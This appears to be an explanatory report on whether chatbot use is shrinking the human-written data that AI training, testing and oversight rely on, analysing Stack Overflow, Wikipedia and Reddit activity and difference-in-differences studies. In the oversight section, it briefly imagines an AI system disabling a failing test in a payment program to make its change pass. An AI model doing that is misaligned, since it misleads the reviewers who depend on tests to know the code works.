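# Does AI use reduce the human-written data that AI training and oversight depend on?

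## What human-made data is used for, and how AI could reduce it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from material that people produced, including web pages, books, software, answers to strangers' questions and ratings of the models' own replies. Most of the people who wrote this material had other purposes. Someone who explained a sorting bug on a forum in 2014 probably wanted to help the person asking. Since late 2022, people have been able to ask a chatbot the same question instead. This is an example of substitution, which means using an AI system in place of an act that would have left human-made data behind. Human-made data is text, code or judgements that people produce without a model writing or deciding for them. The concern is that enough substitution could deprive AI systems of human-made data they still need, and assessing it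 requires knowing what that data is used for.

### Four uses

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and code, one fragment (a "token") at a time. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The total includes some machine-generated text, as well as Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), reference works and source code. A typical example of the human-written text is a thread on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Stack Overflow's network of sites has about 3.4 times the weight of Wikipedia in The Pile, a widely used pretraining collection, according to *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026). The Pile dates from 2020, so the ratio is a poor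 guide to the data mix of current models, which companies don't disclose.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Some of the data used is worked examples. OpenAI, for example, had experienced professionals create data that represents real office work. Other data, called preference data, records which of two or more answers a judge prefers. A judge might see two drafts of a letter declining a job offer and pick the one that sounds less cold. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data among the model's training text but doesn't give the share that came from people.

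Developers also need test questions with trusted answers. Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 5 on several third-party benchmarks, which are standard sets of such questions or tasks. For example, a mathematics benchmark pairs problems with solutions that mathematicians have checked. If a model had supplied the solutions and nobody had checked them, a high score would show only that two models' answers mostly match.

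The last use is oversight, in which people check what AI systems produce or do and correct it. For example, a programmer might review an AI system's change to a payment program, see that the system switched off a failing test instead of fixing the fault, and reject the change. Her verdict is human-made data, whether or not anyone trains on it. The hostile requests that people write to provoke unsafe behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, are also human-made data. OpenAI used such requests, along with others from real use, to compare the safety of GPT-6 Astra with that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

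These uses don't all depend on the same people. A drop in forum posts mostly affects pretraining. Ratings and expert answers often come from paid workers, and AI can reduce this human-made data even if the workers stay, because they can submit a model's judgements instead of their own. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) cites evidence of this among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

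### Stock, flow and who holds the data

The stock of human-made data is what already exists, and the flow is what people add in a given period. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted about 58 million posts on Stack Overflow by June 2023, while the flow had dropped from around 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release. A year of posting adds about 5.4% to that stock at the higher rate and about 3.6% at the lower one. The archive therefore keeps growing even when the flow falls by a third, and a developer who wants explanations of how loops work in Python still has all the existing ones.

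The archive can't contain anything new, such as next spring's software, last week's court ruling, or the fix for a previously unknown fault. Developers still collect new pages. OpenAI gives May 2026 as the approximate end of its web crawling for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic gives July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, both within months of release. But collecting recent pages is cheap, so the dates alone don't establish how much the models would lose without those pages.

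Who holds the data also matters. Anyone online can read a public answer on Stack Overflow, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that only OpenAI can learn from a conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI says it may train on people's use of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions when users send feedback or otherwise allow it.

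When a programmer asks a chatbot her question instead of posting it publicly, the chatbot's company can keep the question, but no person writes an answer. Rival laboratories, university groups and other programmers with the same bug never see the question either. The company with the most users might even benefit, since its private supply of data grows as the public supply shrinks, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this advantage could compound.

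### The paradox of reuse

The more useful a site's content is elsewhere, the fewer people need to visit the site, and the fewer go on to contribute to it. This idea is older than chatbots. Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, introduced it as the "paradox of reuse" in a 2015 talk, *The Sum of All Human Knowledge in the Age of Machines*. Wikipedia was an obvious concern because it depends on peer production, in which many volunteers make a shared resource, and people have to open an article before they can edit it.

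At the time, the threat came from search engines. Google had begun to show fact panels and direct answers beside its links, many of them built on Wikipedia. McMahon, Johnson and Hecht (2017), in *The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google*, tested whether the panels kept people away from Wikipedia. They recruited 224 people on Mechanical Turk, asked each to look up seven things, and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen group, the extension silently removed the panels that drew on Wikipedia. In the main comparison of 438 searches, people went on to Wikipedia 11.1% of the time with the panels and 20.5% of the time without them. The panels also obscured the source of the information. When they appeared, 52% of participants credited Google with it, compared with 9% when the extension had removed them.

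That is good evidence for the half of the paradox about visits. The team did not measure editing, so the feared "death spiral", in which fewer visitors lead to fewer editors and then to worse articles, remained a conjecture.

The conjecture may be too simple, because the effect on contributions depends on which readers stop visiting. Very few readers ever contribute. *The Paradox of Reuse, Language Models Edition*, a blog post Nicholas Vincent published as nmvg just after ChatGPT's release, cites a rough 2011 estimate that 99.98% of Wikipedia's readers never edit. In the post's example, 100 people search for the answer to a programming question and one of them becomes a contributor, and chatbots could reduce that one to zero. But if the people who stop visiting only ever wanted facts like a film star's date of birth, the supply of editors would hardly change.

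Fewer newcomers do not necessarily mean less material. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that new registrations fell by 36% between 2016 and 2025, while the volume of edits rose by 37%. It interprets this as a sign of strain, with a shrinking group working harder, and that may well be right in the long run. The effect of links from other sites to Wikipedia is also unclear. *TWikiL* (2022), a paper on Wikipedia links posted to Twitter, reviews one study that found links on the discussion site Reddit clearly raised readership of the linked articles, and another that found popular posts with Wikipedia links on Reddit and Stack Overflow brought Wikipedia no extra views or edits.

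*Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) predicts that chatbots will intensify the paradox because they can repeat what a site's contributors wrote without naming the site. Chatbots also intensify it by drawing on far more sites than a fact panel does. Much of Wikipedia's traffic now comes from machines, too. Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion views of the site by crawlers, AI bots and other nonhuman agents in 2025, nearly half the number of human views in an average year of the past decade.

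When someone asks an AI instead of visiting Wikipedia, the site loses a reader who might one day have edited. The effect on a question-and-answer site such as Stack Overflow is more direct, because the site loses the question, which is itself a contribution, and the chance for someone else to answer it.

### The claim in four links

The full claim, that AI use erodes a supply on which AI depends, has four links:

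1. People contribute less because of AI.
2. What they still contribute is increasingly machine-written.
3. Nothing else replaces the lost material.
4. Training, evaluation or oversight suffers as a result.

Researchers can test each of these separately. Either a drop in contributions or a rise in machine writing would alone shrink the supply of human-made data. This would cause harm only if the shortfall lasted and made some model, test or check worse.

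A programmer might update software that reads spreadsheets and find that it now turns 3 April into 4 March. If she asks a chatbot instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the site loses one question and any replies it would have drawn. But she might never have posted, because she could have found the answer in an old thread or asked a colleague. If the chatbot replaces either of those, the public record loses nothing. The chatbot might also fail to help, and she might then post a more precise question than the one she started with. Wachs and colleagues also note that contributions to Stack Overflow had been declining for years before generative AI, so a programmer who gave up on the site in 2019 did not leave because of AI.

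Suppose she does post, and a stranger pastes in a chatbot's reply. The site gains a post but no human-made answer. Stack Overflow effectively banned posts written by ChatGPT within a week of its release, but it is unclear how many people obey the ban. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that if many machine-written posts get through, a count of posts will understate the effect of ChatGPT. Some answers are also partly human-made. The stranger might draft a reply with a model, run the code on the updated software, find that it still swaps the day and the month, and correct it. A machine wrote most of that reply, but a person learned that the fix works by testing it.

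Or she keeps the whole thing private. She pastes in the error, tries the first suggestion, complains that it did nothing, tries the second and types "that worked". If her settings allow it, the chatbot's owner now has her question, two attempted fixes and the result of each, which is arguably a richer record than a forum thread. If she instead closes the window without a word as soon as the dates look right, the chat doesn't record that the fix worked, and it fails to replace the thread. Even a complete private chat replaces the thread only for the chatbot's owner. Other replacements are possible. The software's maintainers might document the change, a company might pay programmers to write up similar faults, or a model might generate practice problems whose solutions a program can check automatically. OpenAI reports using synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates,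 for domains and tasks where specialised data is scarce.

Whether the missing thread does harm depends on what a later model can do without it. A model that can read and run the software's code may find the date fault unaided, in which case training has lost nothing of value, but one that has to answer from memory may keep recommending the setting that worked before the update. Someone who wants to test models on the new version needs a question whose answer people have confirmed, and Stack Overflow's voters and commenters used to do some of that confirming for free. A reviewer who has to approve an AI system's repair lacks a public discussion to compare it with.

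The researchers have grown more cautious about this last link. In 2023, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues expected harm to future models, partly because of early work on model collapse, the loss of accuracy or diversity in models trained repeatedly on earlier models' output. Three years later, Wachs and colleagues, whose team shares a member with the earlier one, call it an open question whether AI will always require fresh human content. They add that declining participation hurts the sites' users regardless of what language models need.

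### Less material, less access, less certainty

When people argue about whether AI reduces human-made data, they often treat three kinds of loss as one: less material, less access to it, and less certainty that a person made it. If nobody writes the thread about the date fault, that is a loss of the first kind.

Access to human writing shrinks when an online thread exists but a developer can't collect it. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to keep out. OpenAI states that it designed its crawler to respect such instructions and not to circumvent paywalls. Anthropic makes a similar statement, with the qualifier "where appropriate" for robots.txt. By adding a line to that file, a site owner can stop compliant companies from collecting years of existing writing in later crawls, even if people write as much as before. Developers can sometimes pay for access, and OpenAI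 describes partnerships that may include access to archives that are not public. Private chats are also partly a loss of access, since only one company has them.

Even when a question-and-answer thread exists and anyone is free to copy it, it may be impossible to tell whether a person wrote the answer. This doubt applies even to an answer written entirely by a person in 2026, but not to one from 2014 that nobody has edited since, because no chatbot of the time could have written it. The problem therefore mostly affects newer data. How much it matters depends on the use. In pretraining, a developer might tolerate some doubt about a page that is accurate and well written. The doubt is much more serious for a safety judgement, because a person was asked in order to provide a check that did not come from a model.

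A fall in the number of posts therefore doesn't show whether crawlers can still access them, and the number can hold steady even if the share written by people falls steeply. When many sites block crawlers, that isn't evidence that people have stopped writing.

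## Activity counts on Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and other sites

Programmers asked about 207,000 questions on Stack Overflow in March 2014 and about 1,300 in July 2026. Anyone can check these figures with the Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a free tool for searching the site's records. AI probably explains much of the drop, but the site was already shrinking before ChatGPT, and Wikipedia began losing editors long before that. The drop is therefore not the proof it is often taken to be that AI is reducing the supply of human-made data.

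### Eighteen years of questions

Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Data Explorer, reports question totals going back to 2008. Stack Overflow received 3,744 questions in August 2008, while it was still in private testing. The annual total passed one million in 2011 and two million in 2013, then stayed above two million until 2017. The table gives selected totals from the peak year onwards, with the monthly averages they imply.

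| Year | Questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.18 million | 182,000 |
| 2018 | 1.88 million | 157,000 |
| 2019 | 1.75 million | 146,000 |
| 2020 | 1.85 million | 154,000 |
| 2022 | 1.34 million | 112,000 |
| 2023 | 790,000 | 66,000 |
| 2024 | 400,000 | 33,000 |
| 2025 | 110,000 | 9,000 |
| 2026, January to July | 12,000 | 1,700 |

Stack Overflow users asked 1,072 questions in June 2026, fewer than in any full month since July 2008, when the site's first testers asked four. The count rose to 1,304 in July. *The Ghost Town Graph* (Hermes, 2026) puts it below 1,000 in late October. That is plausible but poorly supported, since the post was written by an AI system and gives no exact number.

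The last point on a monthly chart is also easy to misread, because the month may be incomplete. In early January 2026, Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* reported that monthly questions had fallen to about 300. Huxiu's total for that January is 2,910, so the 300 almost certainly covered only the first few days of the month.

Published question counts for the same month also differ. For December 2025, Techzine's *What does the drought at Stack Overflow teach us?* gives 3,862, Futurism gives 3,607, and Huxiu, in August 2026, gives 3,312. The most likely reason is deletion, because a count that excludes deleted questions falls as moderators remove more of them. Counts for older months also fall, but slowly. Simov Labs' *Data Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 209,224 questions for March 2014 in a dataset that ends in 2022. A personal blog post, *I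 Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, recounted all 216 months up to July 2026 through the site's official interface and found 207,189 for March 2014.

These differences are tiny compared with a 99% fall, but they mean that the count drops when moderators delete more questions, even if people ask just as many.

### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so nearly all of that year's questions were asked before then. The yearly number of questions fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, an average of about 8% a year. It fell by 92% between 2022 and 2025, with annual declines of 41%, 49% and 73%.

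About 40% of the decline in Stack Overflow's yearly questions from 2016 to 2025 had happened by the end of 2022. The share is higher if measured from the record month of March 2014, because the site was down to about 100,000 questions a month at the start of 2023, according to Futurism, which is half the peak. The decline sped up after 2022. Stack Overflow received 110,000 questions in 2025, compared with the 1.05 million or so it would have received if the total had kept falling by 8% a year, or roughly 830,000 at the faster 2020 to 2022 rate of about 15% a year.

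This extrapolation suggests that something new happened after 2022, but it can't identify the cause. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with similar sites where ChatGPT was a weaker substitute, and estimate that ChatGPT reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6% in its first months.

### Moderation, saturation and the pandemic

Many users blame the moderators for Stack Overflow's decline. *Stack overflow is almost dead*, an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, dates the decline to 2014, when the site became much more efficient at closing questions and removing those it judged low quality. Once moderators close a question as a duplicate, nobody can answer it. A newcomer might receive only a link to an eight-year-old thread about a different problem, and never come back. Huxiu cites a 2022 study of 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, received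 no response or were downvoted without justification. In 2018 Jay Hanlon, then a vice-president at Stack Overflow, publicly acknowledged that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

The timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. March 2014 was the highest month, but March 2016 and March 2017 came within about 3% of it, and 2016 was the highest full year. The blogger who recounted the totals for all 216 months dates the sustained decline to March 2018. Stricter moderation may have stopped the site from growing in 2014, but if it also drove many people away, the effect didn't appear in the totals for about four years.

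In a post on Stack Overflow's discussion board, Ericson (2016) guessed that people would put up with downvotes and silence because the site had a reputation for good answers. He noticed that, at the 2014 turn, fewer questions were getting upvotes and more were getting no votes. One of his two theories was that people had begun to ask fewer interesting questions, though he warned that the cause was difficult to infer.

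Users might have asked fewer questions because the site already had answers to the common ones. This saturation explanation also predates ChatGPT. *From Asking to Answering* (2020) reports newcomers' complaints that others had already answered the easy questions. *Friendliness Of Stack Overflow Towards Newbies* (2022) points out that most users only read, and suggests that many have no need to post because someone has already answered a similar question. Stack Overflow's *Year in Review 2016* (2017) also used the word "saturated", but about the site's audience. The company's numbers were flat, and it thought it had reached most of the programmers it was likely to reach without expanding into other languages and neglected groups.

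Activity also declined without AI on a smaller sister site of Stack Overflow, which covers software design and development practice. *Software Engineers' Questions and Answers on Stack Exchange* (2023) reports that the yearly number of questions there peaked in 2011 and then fell steadily until at least 2020. The number of questions without an accepted answer hardly changed, but their share of all questions rose from 32% to 56%. These figures imply that total questions fell by roughly 40%, and that almost all of the loss was in questions with an accepted answer. Saturation would produce this pattern if the easily answered questions ran out first, but a loss of skilled answerers would produce a similar one.

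The pandemic makes the last years before ChatGPT harder to interpret. The Pragmatic Engineer describes a jump in March 2020, when programmers working from home could no longer ask a colleague at the next desk, followed by a faster decline from June. Part of that decline was the end of a temporary rise. Between 2019 and 2022, leaving out the pandemic peak, the total fell by about 8.5% a year, close to the average since 2016. The yearly totals show little sign that Stack Overflow was already collapsing when ChatGPT was released.

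Moderation and saturation are reasonable explanations for a slow decline, but they don't explain why the losses became so much larger after 2022. Moderators did not suddenly become several times stricter, and the archive did not suddenly fill up. Both may still have made the later fall worse. One Reddit user quoted by Futurism thought people were happy to finally have a tool that didn't call their questions stupid. If that's right, some people already wanted to leave because of the moderators, and the chatbot gave them an alternative.

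### Wikipedia's decline began in 2007

English Wikipedia had a similar problem much earlier. Its monthly edits peaked around 2007, and the number of active editors then fell for years. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger, Morgan and Riedl, 2013) traced the fall in editors mainly to newcomers who did not stay. As the site became popular, its editors introduced stricter quality control and software for rejecting bad edits quickly, which helped them cope with a flood of contributions but also turned away well-meaning beginners. Meanwhile, the site's written rules had become hard to change, especially for newer editors.

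*Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) tested whether Wikipedia was a special case by repeating as many of the earlier tests as possible on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia. The results matched those for Wikipedia. Peer production projects often become stricter as they mature and lose newcomers as a result, so a site's decline isn't by itself evidence of substitution. The findings also make the moderation explanation for Stack Overflow more believable, at least for the years before 2022. But the number of new questions on Stack Overflow fell by nine-tenths in three years, while Wikipedia lost editors gradually over many years.

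Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) followed English Wikipedia up to July 2025 and report that article edits have fallen by 55% and monthly active article editors by 69%. The direction is clear, but the exact sizes are hard to interpret because they calculated the changes in edits from logarithms of the counts. The most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the article editing. Reeves and colleagues found little evidence that generative AI had changed these long-term trends. The Signpost reports a 37% rise in edits, but that rise starts from 2016, nine years after the peak, so it doesn't necessarily contradict a long decline.

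Wikipedia's readership has fallen more recently. According to Huxiu, the Wikimedia Foundation updated its bot detection in May 2025 and reclassified some crawlers that had been passing as people. It then found that human visits, which measure reading rather than editing, had dropped by about 8% in a year. Marshall Miller, a senior director of product at the foundation, warned that Wikipedia could lose new editors, as the paradox of reuse predicts, and donors. The foundation's draft plan for 2026–27 describes the change as structural.

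### Reddit, GitHub and automated accounts

Activity on Reddit did not fall as it did on Stack Overflow. Peter Zaitsev, a software company founder quoted in Techzine, says that Reddit has reported significant traffic growth, and he thinks people go there because they want to talk with other humans. Traffic includes people who only read, so posts are a better measure of new material. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, counted posts in 26 communities that offer practical advice on subjects such as law, health and computer faults. They compared the six months after ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1% relative to a baseline of 90 hobby communities.

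Totals could stay steady while AI writing replaced human writing, so Ibrahim and Zaki also ran 274,411 posts through software that estimates how closely a text resembles a language model's output. By 2024–25, the estimated share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones. That difference is too small to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers had reported for Reddit. But the comparison leaves out any increase common to both groups, so it can't establish how much of Reddit is machine-written overall. The main count also ends in May 2023, when chatbots were still new.

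Automated accounts complicate activity counts, even where people label them. Bots make about 15% of all contributions to Wikipedia, and a few of them make a disproportionate number of edits. When Reeves and colleagues tried to exclude bots, they found 2,164 listed in Wikipedia's bot category but could match only 1,710 to accounts.

Counting human activity on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, requires many more guesses. guenhter's *GitHub Language Trends* ranks programming languages by public activity. It first removes every account with "bot" in its name, a list of other known automation tools, and any account with more than 1,000 recorded actions in a month. It also filters out scripts that upload changes all day and projects that someone has flooded with bug reports.

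Rules like these are useful but crude. They would remove a programmer called Abbott, because the name contains "bot", and keep an AI coding tool that works through its owner's account and stays under 1,000 actions. They remove GitHub's assistant Copilot when it acts under its own name, but when a person accepts Copilot's code and uploads it, the upload counts as that person's work. Activity on GitHub could therefore grow, even after careful filtering, while people write less of the code themselves.

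### Cause, value and private channels

Even a count of only human posts wouldn't show why the number changed. The Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency platform, received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, a fall similar to Stack Overflow's. But cryptocurrency markets slumped in 2022 and 2023, and *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) notes that an earlier slump cut the site's questions by 64% between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The archive alone can't separate the effect of the second slump from the effect of AI.

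Ibrahim and Zaki found a similar problem on Reddit, where a decline that looked like an effect of ChatGPT had begun before its release. After the release, posts in communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, for example to identify a half-remembered film, fell by 18.3% relative to hobby communities. The question communities had already been shrinking by about 18% a year against the same baseline, which accounts for the whole drop. The result would still have passed the usual statistical test, and it would have seemed plausible because a chatbot is an obvious substitute for asking in those communities.

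A count also gives basic and advanced questions the same weight. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to grade 54,600 Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Questions also shifted from common topics to rare ones. Han and colleagues saw no similar shift in topics from 2019 to 2022, which is evidence against saturation as the explanation.

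Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports Neha Sharma and Simin Li's finding that novel questions had reached 40.9% of posts seven months after ChatGPT's release, their highest share between 2020 and 2023. These questions were new to the site, often because they combined specialist topics in new ways.

Stack Overflow has probably lost more than repetitive material that its archive already covers. These figures are shares of a total that has almost vanished. If Python questions fell roughly in line with the rest of the site, the number of advanced ones also dropped by close to 90%.

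The count also doesn't show where the missing questions went. A Stack Overflow executive, in a reply reproduced by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. This is fair for the 24 million questions still on the site, but it leaves open who will answer new ones in public. In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. According to ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感*, 83% of respondents to the same survey search online when they first tackle a technical problem, 70% use AI agents and 29% ask people they trust. Respondents could evidently choose several options, so the figures don't show how many questions moved from one place to another.

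Some of the discussion that Stack Overflow has lost may still be public. A freelance developer interviewed in ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* says that programmers now discuss problems in GitHub Issues, where a project's users and developers report and work through faults. The Pragmatic Engineer expects developers to keep helping each other on services such as Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram, where outsiders often can't read the exchange. Stack Overflow's count falls equally whether a question moves to GitHub Issues or to a private group, so it doesn't measure how much discussion is still public.

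## Natural experiments on question-and-answer sites

*ChatGPT vs LLaMA* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2024) counted 674,425 questions on Stack Overflow in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 578,115 in the five months after it, a fall of 14%. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because the site was already shrinking and the later period included Christmas while the earlier one included the summer. To work out how much of it ChatGPT caused, researchers have tried to estimate how much people would have posted without ChatGPT, using data from other websites and from earlier years. Economists call these studies natural experiments because an outside event, rather than the researcher, determines who experiences the change.

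### Comparing Stack Overflow with four other sites

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change at an affected site with the change at less affected ones. Suppose that after ChatGPT's release, posting fell by 20% on Stack Overflow and by 6% on a similar site whose users couldn't easily get ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, posting on Stack Overflow would presumably also have fallen by 6%, to 94% of its earlier level. It fell to 80% instead, which is about 15% lower than 94%, so the estimated effect is a 15% fall. This estimate is right only if posting would have changed by the same percentage at both sites without ChatGPT.

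*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), the published version of a 2023 paper, is the best-known study of this type. It compares Stack Overflow with four other sites. Two of them, Mathematics Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, cover university-level and research-level mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled badly. It scored in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams. The other two, the Russian-language Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault, also cover programming, but ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. Some people there reached it through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

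The team counted posts (questions and answers together) on all five sites for each week from January 2022 to May 2023, and fitted this equation:

$$\log(\text{Posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta \times \text{Treated}_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $p$ is the site and $t$ is the week. The term $\alpha_p$ is each site's usual level of posting, which accounts for Stack Overflow being far bigger than MathOverflow. The term $\lambda_t$ absorbs anything that affected all five sites in the same week, such as a shared holiday. $\text{Treated}$ equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release onwards, and zero otherwise, so $\beta$ is the change on Stack Overflow after the release beyond the change on the other sites. The term $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is the remaining variation.

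The estimate of $\beta$ is −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means that posting on Stack Overflow was about 15% lower ($1 - e^{-0.163} \approx 0.15$), on average over the six months, than expected from the comparison sites. The standard error is 0.058, which gives a plausible range of roughly 5% to 24%.

An average over six months understates the effect at the end of that period if people adopted ChatGPT gradually. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated the effect week by week and found that the shortfall grew to about 25% by the end of April 2023, then levelled off around when traffic to ChatGPT peaked.

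The result for questions alone is weaker, with an estimated fall of about 10% (coefficient −0.105) that isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The plausible range runs from a 20% fall to a 1% rise. Since posts include answers, answers must have fallen by more than questions. The raw counts from Da Silva and colleagues show the same pattern, with answers down 22%. The number of unanswered questions stayed at about 249,000 in both five-month periods, so almost all of the lost questions would have received an answer at the earlier rate.

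### How firm the 25% is

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call 25% a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect. Some users of the comparison sites probably turned to ChatGPT as well, and the method counts their departure as part of the normal decline.

But this reasoning only addresses errors that make the estimate too small. The estimate would be too large if Stack Overflow was already declining faster than the other sites for reasons specific to it. Ibrahim and Zaki raise this objection because an estimate based on comparing Stack Overflow with other websites still includes the effects of anything that affected only Stack Overflow.

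From 2016 to 2022, the number of weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 7,000 each year. The midpoints of the "before" and "after" periods are about eight months apart. At the old rate, weekly posts would have fallen by nearly 5,000 from about 60,000 between those midpoints, or about 8%, even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The comparison with other sites removes this 8% only if those sites were declining at a similar rate.

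Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested for this by allowing each site its own trend and, separately, by extending the data back to 2019. They report that the result held in both tests and when they dropped the Russian and Chinese sites. The last check matters because the start of the invasion of Ukraine is visible in the posting data. The 25% is therefore a reasonable estimate for the spring of 2023, but calling it a "lower bound" overstates its certainty.

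The team stopped the comparison in May 2023, although weekly posts on Stack Overflow kept falling and reached about 30,000 a year later. By then, newer models were much better at mathematics, and people in Russia and China had other models to choose from, so the four comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. The cleanest evidence covers only the first six months, and there is no comparison of this quality for the much larger falls of 2024 and 2025.

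### Other estimates for Stack Overflow

Another way to estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT is to compare a site with itself a year earlier. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, counted the daily questions in each of the 50 most popular topics on Stack Overflow from October 2021 to mid-March 2022 and from October 2022 to mid-March 2023. A usual Christmas drop and January recovery should appear in both periods, so only an unusual drop in the second period counts as an effect. They plot the results week by week, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues summarise them as a decline of roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

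Burtch and colleagues also used a synthetic control to estimate the loss of visitors. The control was a weighted mix of other popular websites whose combined traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's before the release. After the release, Stack Overflow had about a million fewer daily visits than the mix predicted, or 12% of its earlier traffic. Questions seem to have fallen by a larger percentage than visits, so some people probably still came to read old answers but had stopped posting.

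*Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* (Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides a third estimate, using several designs that make comparisons within Stack Overflow. It finds that ChatGPT reduced the number of questions by 14.09% on average and by 27.88% by May 2023.

| Study | Comparison | Average fall | Later or peak fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Four other sites | 15% of posts; 10% of questions | 25% of posts by the end of April 2023 |
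| Burtch and colleagues | Same topics a year earlier | None given | About 20% within 15 weeks |
| Xue and colleagues | Within Stack Overflow | 14.09% of questions | 27.88% of questions by May 2023 |
| Da Silva and colleagues | None | 14% of questions | None given |

The estimates agree fairly well, which gives them some support because the comparisons have different weaknesses. For example, a problem with the Russian and Chinese sites can't distort a comparison with the previous year. But all four studies use the same site's records over nearly the same months, so they are not four independent tests. Their agreement may also be partly luck. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that Xue and colleagues estimated a fall of only 2.6% in the 2023 conference version of their study, less than a fifth of the average they later published.

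Evidence about individual programmers is weaker. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of 89,184 developers to compare people who used ChatGPT with people of similar age, experience and occupation who did not. ChatGPT users were only about 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute every week. The researchers think the survey understates the difference because Stack Overflow recruited most respondents through its own channels, so people who had stopped using the site were less likely to see it. This is plausible, but it also makes the survey weak evidence for the larger estimates.

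### Why Reddit matters to the comparison

Burtch and colleagues repeated their analysis on Reddit communities that discuss many of the same programming topics and found no detectable fall in posts. They attribute this to Reddit's "social fabric". Stack Overflow discourages small talk and concentrates on answers, while people also use Reddit to socialize, which a chatbot is less able to replace.

The number of Reddit posts about Python did not fall in early 2023, which is evidence that something specific to Stack Overflow changed. If programmers had needed less help, for example because fewer of them were starting new projects, posts should have fallen on Reddit too. However, some programmers may have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, which could have hidden a loss of other Reddit users to ChatGPT.

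Gao and Hahn (2025), as reported by Ibrahim and Zaki, estimated that posts in 17 Reddit advice communities fell by 8.3%. Like Burtch and colleagues, Gao and Hahn used the previous year as the comparison, which accounts for seasonal changes but not for a trend already under way.

To measure how much such trends can matter, Ibrahim and Zaki ran their own comparison of advice and hobby communities at 66 pretend launch dates, all before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect had to be zero. For advice communities, the results ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%. An apparent effect of 8.3% could therefore come entirely from different trends in two groups of communities. At the real launch date, posts in advice communities rose slightly, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge that their method would often miss a true fall smaller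 than about 14%, so their result is stronger evidence against a large decline than against a modest one.

Stack Overflow's earlier decline is a better guide than anything on Reddit to how much its activity would have fallen anyway. The 10% fall in questions over six months is not much larger than that trend could produce, but the 25% fall in posts is harder to explain that way.

### Did beginners or experienced users cut back?

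The studies differ on which users posted less. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues grouped posts by how many times the author had posted before, and compared each group with posts by similar users on three of the four other sites. They left out the fourth, Segmentfault, because it didn't provide the necessary records.

| Author's earlier posts | Weekly posts before ChatGPT | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
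| None | 9,500 | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | Almost 20,000 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 17,500 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 16,000 | 15% |

Posting fell least among first-time posters. Among people with more than ten posts, answers fell more than questions. The team suggests that answering became less rewarding as fewer people visited the site to see the answers.

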